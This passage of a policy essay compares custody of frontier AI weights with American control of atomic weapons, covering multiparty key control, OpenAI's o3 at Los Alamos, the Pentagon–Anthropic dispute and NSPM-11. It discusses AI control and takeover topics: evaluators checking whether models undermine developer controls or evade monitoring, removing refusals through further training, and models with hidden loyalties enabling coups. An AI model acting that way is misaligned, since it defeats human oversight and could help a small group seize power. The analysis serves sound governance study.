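The American government faced the same trade-off when it kept capsules apart from bombs. The armed forces' complaint that an aircraft might have to land and collect a capsule corresponds to the 19 percent in the second row. The government could not have adopted the rule in the third row, because a capsule cannot be divided among three parties so that any two of them can produce it.

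In other ways the capsule was better than shares of a key. A thief can photograph a share and leave it in the holder's safe, and nobody may ever notice. A capsule returned from a base was again separate from its bomb, but two holders who have combined their shares both know the key from then on. A careful designer would therefore have the shares combined only inside a sealed module that erases the key afterwards. Belfield describes a form of multiparty control that avoids assembling a key at all. The chips for a training run would start only after every party had approved the work with its own digital signature, which he calls akin to distributing a veto.

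Laboratories already use a weaker version of the same idea. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation among the measures that protect its weights, alongside limits on outgoing data. Requiring two employees makes theft or error harder, but both answer to the same company's management, much like the two parties to the capsule procedure once both were military.

### Copies that nobody locked

These devices control only copies of the weights that were encrypted from the start. The weights are ordinary numbers, and anyone who gets them before the owner encrypts them, or from a machine that has decrypted them, can run them on any suitable chip. A secure module would not protect Llama or Kimi K3, because thousands of people may already have the weights.

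Even an unpublished model has checkpoints and variants on many machines before anyone could seal it. Gekker and colleagues note that work on confidential computing has focused on running finished models, though training systems contain equally sensitive material.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed building controls into the chips used to train models. The chips would encrypt weights before releasing them and could block large calculations by anyone without a current licence. A model trained entirely on such chips might never exist in readable form outside them. The report's researchers were confident that some version was technically feasible but said that several problems needed more work. The controls would not apply to a laboratory that trained on older chips.

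Inspectors from another country would need still more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring how people use a model works only if it covers every running copy. It proposes keeping the weights in a few places, such as the data centre that trained them, with security that the other side can verify. It expects protection against the strongest states to take many years to develop and urges governments to start early.

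To lock a model completely, a custodian would have to install the security equipment before training began. A government that took charge of an existing model would receive a file that had already been on training clusters, test machines and cloud providers' servers. Encrypting its own copy would not stop anyone who had kept another from using it.

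## Copies held for the military, and the supplier's terms

The American government already runs some private companies' models on its own machines, and a nuclear weapons laboratory has received the weights of an OpenAI model. In the 1940s the armed forces asked a civilian agency for the bombs it held, whereas now they buy models from the companies that own them, so the argument is about the terms of sale. The Pentagon tried to buy Anthropic's Claude without the company's limits on its use, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon shut it out of defence work.

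### The weights that went to Los Alamos

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on its newest supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories. In August, Los Alamos reported that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, for work that included studying ageing plutonium. Researchers could not type weapons data into a public chat service, so the laboratory had to run the model where it kept the data.

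The delivery looked a lot like a transfer of atomic material, if the one published account of it is right. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating, who wrote the article, visited the laboratory the following January, so he did not see the delivery, and he names no source for it. OpenAI and the laboratory did not mention briefcases in their announcements. The story is plausible, because Keating interviewed the people who run the machine and a drive is an easy way to get a large file into a closed system, but nobody else seems to have confirmed it.

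Unlike the scientists who handed over their plutonium in 1945, OpenAI kept a copy of what it delivered. It had started selling access to o3 in April 2025, weeks before the delivery, and continued afterwards. Armed guards could stop a thief from taking the weights, which mattered to OpenAI, but they did not keep o3's abilities from the public, because anyone with a subscription could already use the model.

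The laboratory gained privacy and some independence. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system without a connection to the wider internet. If that is accurate, OpenAI cannot remotely read the scientists' questions, change the weights or switch the model off. A letter to OpenAI like the one that stopped Fable 5 would not by itself stop o3 on Venado, because somebody at the laboratory would have to act.

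OpenAI kept some influence through its staff. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), it promised to support nuclear security work with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would carry out the review or whether the reviewers could veto a use. Neither party said whether the laboratory may train the model further or whether laboratory staff can read the weight file. If they can, they have every custody function over that copy in practice, and only the contract stops them from altering it.

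A sealed copy also goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks before the laboratory announced that o3 was in service. The laboratory cannot make the next model itself, so it has to go back to the supplier, which can attach conditions each time. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it". Venado's move to the secure network also cut off unclassified research projects that had been using the machine. The laboratory planned two more supercomputers partly for that reason.

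Civilians, not the military, hold this copy. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, a civilian agency within the Department of Energy. That department took over the weapons laboratories that had once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. So the Commission's civilian successors possess the weights, as the Commission possessed the bombs, but a private company owns the model and has its own copies.

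### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to a later Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic and the department signed a $200 million contract that July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

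In September 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools, and the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two. Those two barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

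The department was also unhappy with how the model behaved. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, reports from the court record that Claude had refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work. A later disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad increased the department's doubts.

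A contract clause restrains the customer but leaves the model able to do the forbidden task. An AI supplier can also train the model to refuse the task, which the Commission could not do with a plutonium capsule. The refusal is part of the weights, so an agency with Claude's weights in its own building would still encounter it. The agency could remove it with further training, which takes little compute, but it would need a readable copy of the weights and would probably be breaking its contract.

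The talks collapsed in late February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent two notices designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, each under a different statute. The government had normally reserved this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in their other business.

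The department could not drop Anthropic's models immediately. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), relaying CNBC's reporting, says the department used them to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed. In September, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). These seven months of continued dependence support the department's complaint that it relied too heavily on one firm, and also suggest that officials did not expect Anthropic to sabotage the model in the meantime.

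### What each side wants the terms to say

The department's public case comes mainly from Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company's terms forbid using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He asked who was in the department's supply chain besides weapons developers. The ban he described is much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition. He may have been thinking of the company's general terms or an earlier version, but by Anthropic's account the March dispute was about those two limits.

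A better argument for the department, similar to the one General Nichols made about the bomb, is that commanders need to know beforehand whether a tool will do a lawful task. The department can add that the Atomic Energy Commission had a public mandate, whereas Anthropic is an unelected company whose directors answer to shareholders.

Amodei says that the military, not the company, must make operational decisions, and that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He excludes autonomous weapons because he thinks today's models are too unreliable to choose targets without a person. The company's concern about surveillance is that AI could threaten Americans' privacy on a scale that was not practical before.

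A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" is agreeing partly to rules that its customer has yet to write. The Pentagon can rewrite its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, without asking Congress. American agencies can also buy location records from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. The department can reply that makers of aircraft and missiles accept the same uncertainty, and that anyone who dislikes the rules should ask Congress to change them. That reply would be stronger if Congress had passed laws on the military use of these models.

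OpenAI has asked for legislation on the riskiest military uses, and its existing contracts set limits that resemble Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the principles OpenAI published in July, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions in its work with the department. The department has not designated OpenAI a risk, so such limits cannot fully explain what happened to Anthropic. The two contracts may differ on who interprets the limits. The department has much more freedom under a ban it interprets itself than under one the supplier enforces, and OpenAI's summary is too short to show which kind it accepted.

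### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic challenged the two notices in different courts because the statutes required it. The results conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because Congress defined the risk differently in each law.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage or malicious subversion by an adversary | Denial, disruption or manipulation of a system by "any person" |
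| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Ruling in effect | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had acted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. She ruled that this violated the First Amendment and saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

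The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was applying the broader law. In the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work that the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that they did not matter, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, finding that the company lost the business because it refused the contract terms.

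Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). A supplier that announces its limits before the sale, unlike a saboteur, gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere, though the majority is right that a system that fails on a mission has failed whatever its maker intended. Almost every software company can also change its own product, so a test that ignores motive could cover many contractors. The majority narrowed the test somewhat by requiring a reasonable fear for national-security work.

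On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress had required. The majority had called such lapses harmless because a hearing would not have changed his decision, but the hearing would have been Anthropic's chance to change it. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the company, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

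The government argued on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected that it would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Unless the judges acted in the last days of November, the dispute entered December undecided, with Claude still shut out of defence work.

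### The directive of June 2026

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump made the department's position policy for all agencies that do national security work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs them to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. One aim is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. No such gap could have existed for the atomic bomb in 1947, because nobody could buy one.

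Section 2(c) contains the passage most relevant to custody. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend. They must also ensure that no one can disable or degrade the system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also requires "steerable" systems, and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.

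Trump wants suppliers to lose the power to withdraw access to a model or alter it on their own initiative, and he wants agencies to have some power to alter it themselves. A contract can't fully deliver what the wording demands, because a company forbidden to switch off a service on its own servers would still be able to do so. Read literally, the passage would require a copy on machines that the supplier cannot reach, as at Los Alamos. Even that copy might not satisfy the wording if the model has been trained to refuse a lawful task, since the refusal can also prevent use.

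Agencies could avoid a supplier's terms by choosing an open-weight model, and the memorandum encourages them to adapt open-source technology. But they would give up the newest closed models, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The government's wish for a supply that cannot be cut off does not extend to other customers. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department's export order relied on Anthropic's ability to switch its models off.

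Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, interprets the provision as referring to firms that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text does not mention usage limits, but section 2(c) makes that reading reasonable, and Anthropic is the obvious example.

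The memorandum also limits the government. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain accountable for civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses these assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). They give Anthropic less than it asked for, because lawful surveillance would remain allowed at any scale. Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons rule whose future content Anthropic had declined to accept in advance.

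### The National Security Agency's part

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks. It belongs to the Defense Department, and its directors have been serving generals or admirals. Executive Order 14409 had already let its director decide which new models count as covered frontier models. NSPM-11 adds several tasks, most of them shared with the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence or the Secretary of Energy.

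The NSA is to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, including against distillation, through its AI Security Center. This help may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint attack exercises and better data centre security. The NSA's director also works with others on a common security baseline for AI in national security agencies, standard methods for testing models, plans for secure computing facilities, and setting up exchanges through which agencies can share data and models across separate networks.

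None of this gives the NSA ownership of a company's model or a general right to take its weights. The agency would help guard and test models that remain private property. A laboratory that accepts the NSA's help with vetting and data-centre security would have a military agency assisting its guards but would keep ownership and supervision, much as the Commission did at Site Baker.

A supplier that delivers one copy of a model to one agency may later find that the model is running on several networks. The government could easily count the copies if every transfer were logged, but the company would find it nearly impossible because it has no access to the networks. The memorandum leaves such details to later guidance and a classified annex.

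### Three parties and no custody law

The dispute over custody of the bombs was between the civilian Commission and the armed forces, both under the president. The disputes over AI involve civilian officials, the military and a company. Hegseth and Michael are civilians who want the armed forces to have wider use of the models, so the limits Anthropic defends bind the civilian leadership as much as the military.

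Anthropic is an odd stand-in for the Atomic Energy Commission, which held the bombs but had no say over their use. Anthropic wants a say over two kinds of use, even if the Defense Department has its own copy of the weights. By seeking to limit lawful uses, the company is asking for a power that Congress never gave the Commission. Its best answer is that a seller may decline to sell. That is true of most goods, though the government's need for this one may be greater.

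No federal statute appears to divide custody of a frontier model among the three. The laws at issue in the Anthropic cases concern which suppliers the department may exclude, and the export rules that Lutnick invoked concern transfers to foreigners. Trump wrote NSPM-11 under his general powers as president, and cited an information-security law only to identify the officials responsible for particular systems. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It replaced one on the same subject that Biden issued in October 2024, and the next president can replace it without a vote in Congress.

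## Which lessons of civilian control over the military survive

Atomic weapons are the best-documented precedent for a law on custody of frontier models. The standard work on their custody is *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of the American system since 1945 by the political scientist Peter Feaver. The rules in that history that worked because of how people behave in organisations have a better chance of working for AI than those that worked because of the physical properties of a plutonium capsule.

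### Always, never and all day

Feaver's central idea is the always/never dilemma, which he explained to a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). To deter an enemy, American nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack. They must also never go off by accident or without a valid order, because a single explosion could start a catastrophic war. A measure that serves one aim often undermines the other. For example, a coded lock that stops a rogue officer from using a weapon can also stop a loyal officer from carrying out a valid order if the code has not arrived.

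Political leaders can keep the means of firing nuclear weapons close to themselves, which is called assertive control, or give them to commanders and rely on their judgement, which is called delegative control. War on the Rocks notes that nuclear states have moved back and forth between the two, and Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* warns that some may loosen control during a crisis.

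The Atomic Energy Commission's storerooms were a form of assertive control. In May 1957 Eisenhower loosened control by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get a decision from him, a practice called pre-delegation. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) reports that up to seven senior commanders had such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. It also treats strict civilian control as a separate requirement that can conflict with both "always" and "never".

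A model on general sale has to be available for constant use, which no arsenal has had to be. For nuclear weapons, "always" meant always ready, and the United States prepared for nuclear war for decades without fighting one. If a model receives 100 million requests a day and a person needs one minute to approve each, the company would need about 208,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Companies instead write the conditions of use in advance and let customers act on them, which amounts to pre-delegation on a very large scale. Eisenhower wanted each of his commanders briefed on the letter and spirit of his instructions, while a company gives its authority to anyone with an email address and a payment card.

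At 100 million requests a day, a safeguard that fails once in a million requests would still fail 100 times a day, so it could not meet a standard of "never." Switching the model off isn't a simple answer either, because legitimate users lose access too, as they did in the 18-day ban that Rasser recounts.

One advantage of constant use is that a company can see every day how often its filters miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, at least among the cases it detects, and adjust them within hours. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear command system under a real attack, and Feaver warned the senators that people may understand a reform's side effects only after thoroughly exercising the system.

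### Holding a model and using it

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission held the atomic bombs that the armed forces would have dropped. This separation worked because the armed forces could not use a bomb while its nuclear capsule was in a civilian storeroom, and the Commission had no bombers, so neither could have started an atomic war without the other's help.

The armed forces found a way round even this arrangement. In June 1950, two days after the Korean War began, General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command made a secret agreement with General Robert Montague, who commanded Sandia Base. By LeMay's account, his command could take the bombs stored there if the Soviet Union attacked and nobody could reach the president. Feaver calls this problem the "paradox of control". When superiors impose restrictions that could prevent subordinates from doing their jobs, the subordinates devise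 workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

An equivalent arrangement for AI would give the weights to a body that had no use for the model. That body would run the model for agencies and companies, which could not run it without permission. Sealed hardware could enforce this for one copy. But the developer would normally keep its own copies, and a rival might release a similar model within months, so a refusal by the custodian would have much less effect than one by the Atomic Energy Commission.

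A holder of model weights can use them without anyone's help. The Atomic Energy Commission would have needed aircraft, crews and targets to use a bomb, but the machines that hold a model in memory can also run it. Developers routinely run their own models in-house, where no customer or outside partner need be involved, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is a primer on this practice. Giving the weights to a government agency would not separate custody from use again, because the agency could run the model too.

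### Two people for one act

The two-person rule applied the idea behind the Commission's custodians at air bases to the armed forces' own staff. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile's launch centre, two officers had to turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another launch centre also had to send the command.

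The two-person rule depended on physical facts. Arming or launching a weapon happened in a particular room, had to be done by hand, and was rare enough that requiring a second person was little burden. AI companies can impose a similar rule through software that blocks an action until a second named person approves it, as they already do for access to weights. The rule should also cover further training, changes to misuse filters and decisions to release a model. It is just as important for changes to standing instructions, because one employee could use them to alter a model's behaviour for all its users in a minute without changing the weights.

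The protection a two-person rule gives depends on how the pairs are chosen. Suppose 100 employees have access to the controls and two of them are dishonest. If anyone can act alone, both are a danger. If software picks two people at random, only one of the 4,950 possible pairs consists of the two dishonest employees. If staff choose their own partners, those two can choose each other, and the rule protects against mistakes but not conspiracy.

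The rule requiring two approvals must also apply to the administrators of the approval software. Companies will also be tempted to let an AI system give the second approval, since it is fast and always available. But two copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same faults, so a second approval from a copy adds very little protection if someone has tampered with those weights.

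If a company requires two employees to approve a decision, its chief executive can still overrule both. Joint approval protects the public better when the people approving answer to different organisations, for example if both the company and an outside examiner must approve a release. The same principle could apply to officials, since Commerce needed no other department's formal approval to send the letter that stopped Fable 5.

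Two-person control works only for the small but important group of people who can alter or release a closed model. It does not apply to customers, who type their requests alone, or to anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

### Authorisation without possession

Once the government had sent weapons to bases around the world, it relied on coded locks, which Feaver and Geers describe as systems that separate possession from usability. The lock was part of the weapon, and the soldiers who had it lacked the laboratory needed to rebuild the weapon.

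The closest equivalent is a model that stays on its owner's servers. OpenAI has defended its military work on these grounds. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI, quotes the company's national security chief, who argued that autonomous weapons need "inference at the edge", meaning a model that runs on or near the weapon. She said that because OpenAI would offer the Pentagon only a cloud service, nobody could build its models directly into weapons or sensors.

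Her argument is sound for a drone that has to work while an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a drone with a good connection, and it does not apply to an analyst who uses a cloud model to choose targets from a desk. An owner who controls where the model runs knows which machine does the calculation. To control what the model is used for, the owner also has to read the requests or trust the customer.

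Military users have a strong reason to want their own copy of a model's weights. Feaver and Geers point out that a coded lock must not stop an officer with pre-delegated authority, because he has to act when nobody can reach him. He must therefore already have everything he needs to make an order look genuine to his subordinates. A combat unit that may lose its connection needs local weights for much the same reason. According to CIGI, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has helped start-ups that want to put AI on the battlefield.

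Authority can also spread further than its owner intended. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the Pentagon on nuclear planning, wrote that the Pacific command in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and that Admiral Harry Felt had passed his emergency authority down to the commanders below him. AI customers pass on access too. Resellers, for example, gave Chinese laboratories access to Claude. Users who find the controls too strict can also change supplier, as Hugging Face's staff did when they turned to an open-weight model during the July break-in.

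Requiring authorisation can still help control frontier AI when the owner keeps the weights and monitors accounts. But it is a less complete substitute for physical custody than coded locks on nuclear weapons were, because a customer refused by one service can try other models, an option soldiers with a locked warhead did not have.

### Experts with their own access

Los Alamos belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the people who best understood the bomb worked for the agency that had custody of it. That was one of Truman's reasons for refusing to transfer the stockpile to the military. The advantage did not last long, because by 1950 soldiers were maintaining the weapons.

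Most of the experts and equipment for AI are inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set hazard levels and send independent examiners into the companies to check that their protections match those levels. It borrows from the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories while they build weapons.

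A voluntary version began on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The agreements let them see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. A team of six from Apollo is to spend four months inside the company examining whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' controls, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

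Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

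These are better terms than an outside auditor usually gets, but they rest on a contract that the inspected company could decline to renew. A legal right of entry would fix that. A public agency would still have to find people able to use the access and pay them enough to turn down jobs at the companies. Its experts would also need continual practice, because knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly.

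The principle of civilian control survives because it never depended on weapons being scarce. An examiner needs access to one copy of the model, its records and the people who made it. Copies elsewhere do not make the examination less accurate, though they limit what anyone can do about the results.

### Records for the legislature

The 1946 Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Commission to keep it fully and currently informed. Feaver credits far-sighted members of Congress with pressing the executive to adopt coded locks, which they could do because they knew something about how the armed forces kept the weapons. That knowledge relied on records that were possible because there were few bombs and each was in one place.

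Nobody can keep a register of every copy of a model as governments can for atomic weapons, but a company can record how it uses its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. He wants companies to delay the arrival of more capable AI, and argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs this kind of report, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He has medium confidence in the proposal.

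Small gaps in counting chips would matter less than they do with plutonium. If an auditor overlooked 1 percent of a company's 100,000 H100 chips, those 1,000 chips could do about 3.4 × 10^24 operations of training in 100 days, roughly a thirtieth of the old American reporting threshold. That would not be enough to produce a new frontier model at present, but it would be more than enough to train an existing one further, including to remove its refusals.

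Legislators also cannot predict what a model will do by counting chips. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. No instrument can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one in that way, so a legislature also needs reports of what models have done.

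Some American states have begun to impose oversight requirements on AI developers. As Tam explains in *United States*, California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has focused on internal reporting and whistleblower protection. At the federal level, companies have only made promises. Companies in the White House accord aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. None of these measures gives Congress the regular information that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received.

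The Congress elected in November could change that. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, who wants strong rules, doubts that a strict standalone law could win that many Republicans. He thinks mandatory incident reports to Congress might, but says the evidence is less clear than for chip controls.

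### One president on both sides

In the 1940s, defenders of the Commission treated civilian custody as protection against military power, and in a limited sense it was. It offered much less protection against the president, who appointed the commissioners, commanded the armed forces and could direct the Commission to deliver bombs to the military. The Commission could delay these transfers, as it did in 1961, but could not stop them.

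Civilian control means that elected leaders and their appointees command the soldiers. Divided power means that a leader needs the agreement of people he cannot order to agree, such as legislators and judges. An arrangement can provide civilian control without dividing power. The AI disputes of 2026 show how easily people confuse the two. Lutnick, Hegseth and Michael were all civilians, so putting the models under their control would have fully satisfied the principle of civilian control.

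In practice, the number of people needed for a launch limited the president. Feaver divides the nuclear command system into hardware (such as locks), software (rules and procedures) and "wetware" (the people who carry them out). He told the senators that the human part would matter most. A launch order has to pass through advisers, commanders and crews who are trained to refuse illegal orders. Engineers could have removed these people from the launch sequence decades ago, but Feaver said every generation of leaders thought that would be extremely foolish.

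A Soviet case best shows the value of having a person in the chain of command. In September 1983 a warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. In the United States in 1973, by contrast, the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. A force that removes officers for asking such questions will have fewer people ready to refuse an order.

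The human check on nuclear launches was real but unreliable, and American policy still preserves it. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In February 2026 a senior defence official said the department was not considering any policy to hand that decision to AI.

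Other uses of force have no comparable commitment, and AI has already reduced the time to reconsider. Just Security reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the Iran war, or about one every three minutes. Feaver thinks the best reforms give leaders more time to deliberate, so a system that mainly speeds up decisions works against the check he values most.

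### Orders that need no soldiers

Anyone trying to seize a state illegally has always had to persuade or frighten many soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for human cooperation altogether. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers, police and officials, a handful of people might be enough.

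*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to existing dictators. They too depend on people to run the state, but a completely loyal automated army and police force could suppress an uprising without them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new model and gradually use it to gather power for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about hidden loyalties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning that a system, like a human spy, might appear to serve the law and the public while secretly advancing the interests of a small group. Since every copy has the same weights, a few compromised systems could corrupt a whole workforce.

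One proposed check is for developers and governments to design AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including company executives and the head of state. These refusals would, in effect, replace those that used to come from soldiers.

Refusal by copies of an AI model would differ from refusal by military officers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illegal order needs ten officers and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. For ten copies of a model that always respond alike, with the same 10 percent chance of refusing, it is only 10 percent. If good training made the model refuse 99 percent of the time, the copies would be more reliable than the officers. But anyone who had the weights could remove the refusal from all ten copies at once by further training, which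 nobody can do to officers.

It is also hard to say who should decide which orders are illegal. Legality is often disputed when an order arrives, and a commander can fairly object that a supplier in San Francisco should not settle the question in advance. The Defense Department has already excluded Anthropic partly because of that worry, and Trump's June memorandum calls for systems that agencies can steer. A model that firmly refused some orders on its own would protect the "never" half of Feaver's dilemma but somewhat weaken the "always" half, and current policy has the opposite priority.

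Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outside experts to audit models, and the process that produced them, for hidden loyalties. They also want companies to secure training against insiders. But a loyalty designed to appear only in rare circumstances may not appear in a test. Auditors can search for one and look for unexplained changes in the training records, but they cannot yet prove that none exists. Security measures also work best against junior staff, while the person with the most to gain may run the company.

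Another recommendation is to give several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has them alone, and to keep any single official from commanding too much of the military's AI. This comes closest to a real division of power, but it conflicts with security because every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Giving these bodies access through the AI company's service avoids extra copies but lets the company cut them off.

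A more basic objection is that the danger is remote. Armed forces still need people to fuel, repair and load almost everything, and no government could police a large country with today's robots. This is good reason to doubt that an automated coup is close. The objection is less persuasive against the company scenario, which needs computers and privileged access but no robot soldiers. Rules on access are also easier to pass before anyone benefits from breaking them.

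### Dividing control on purpose

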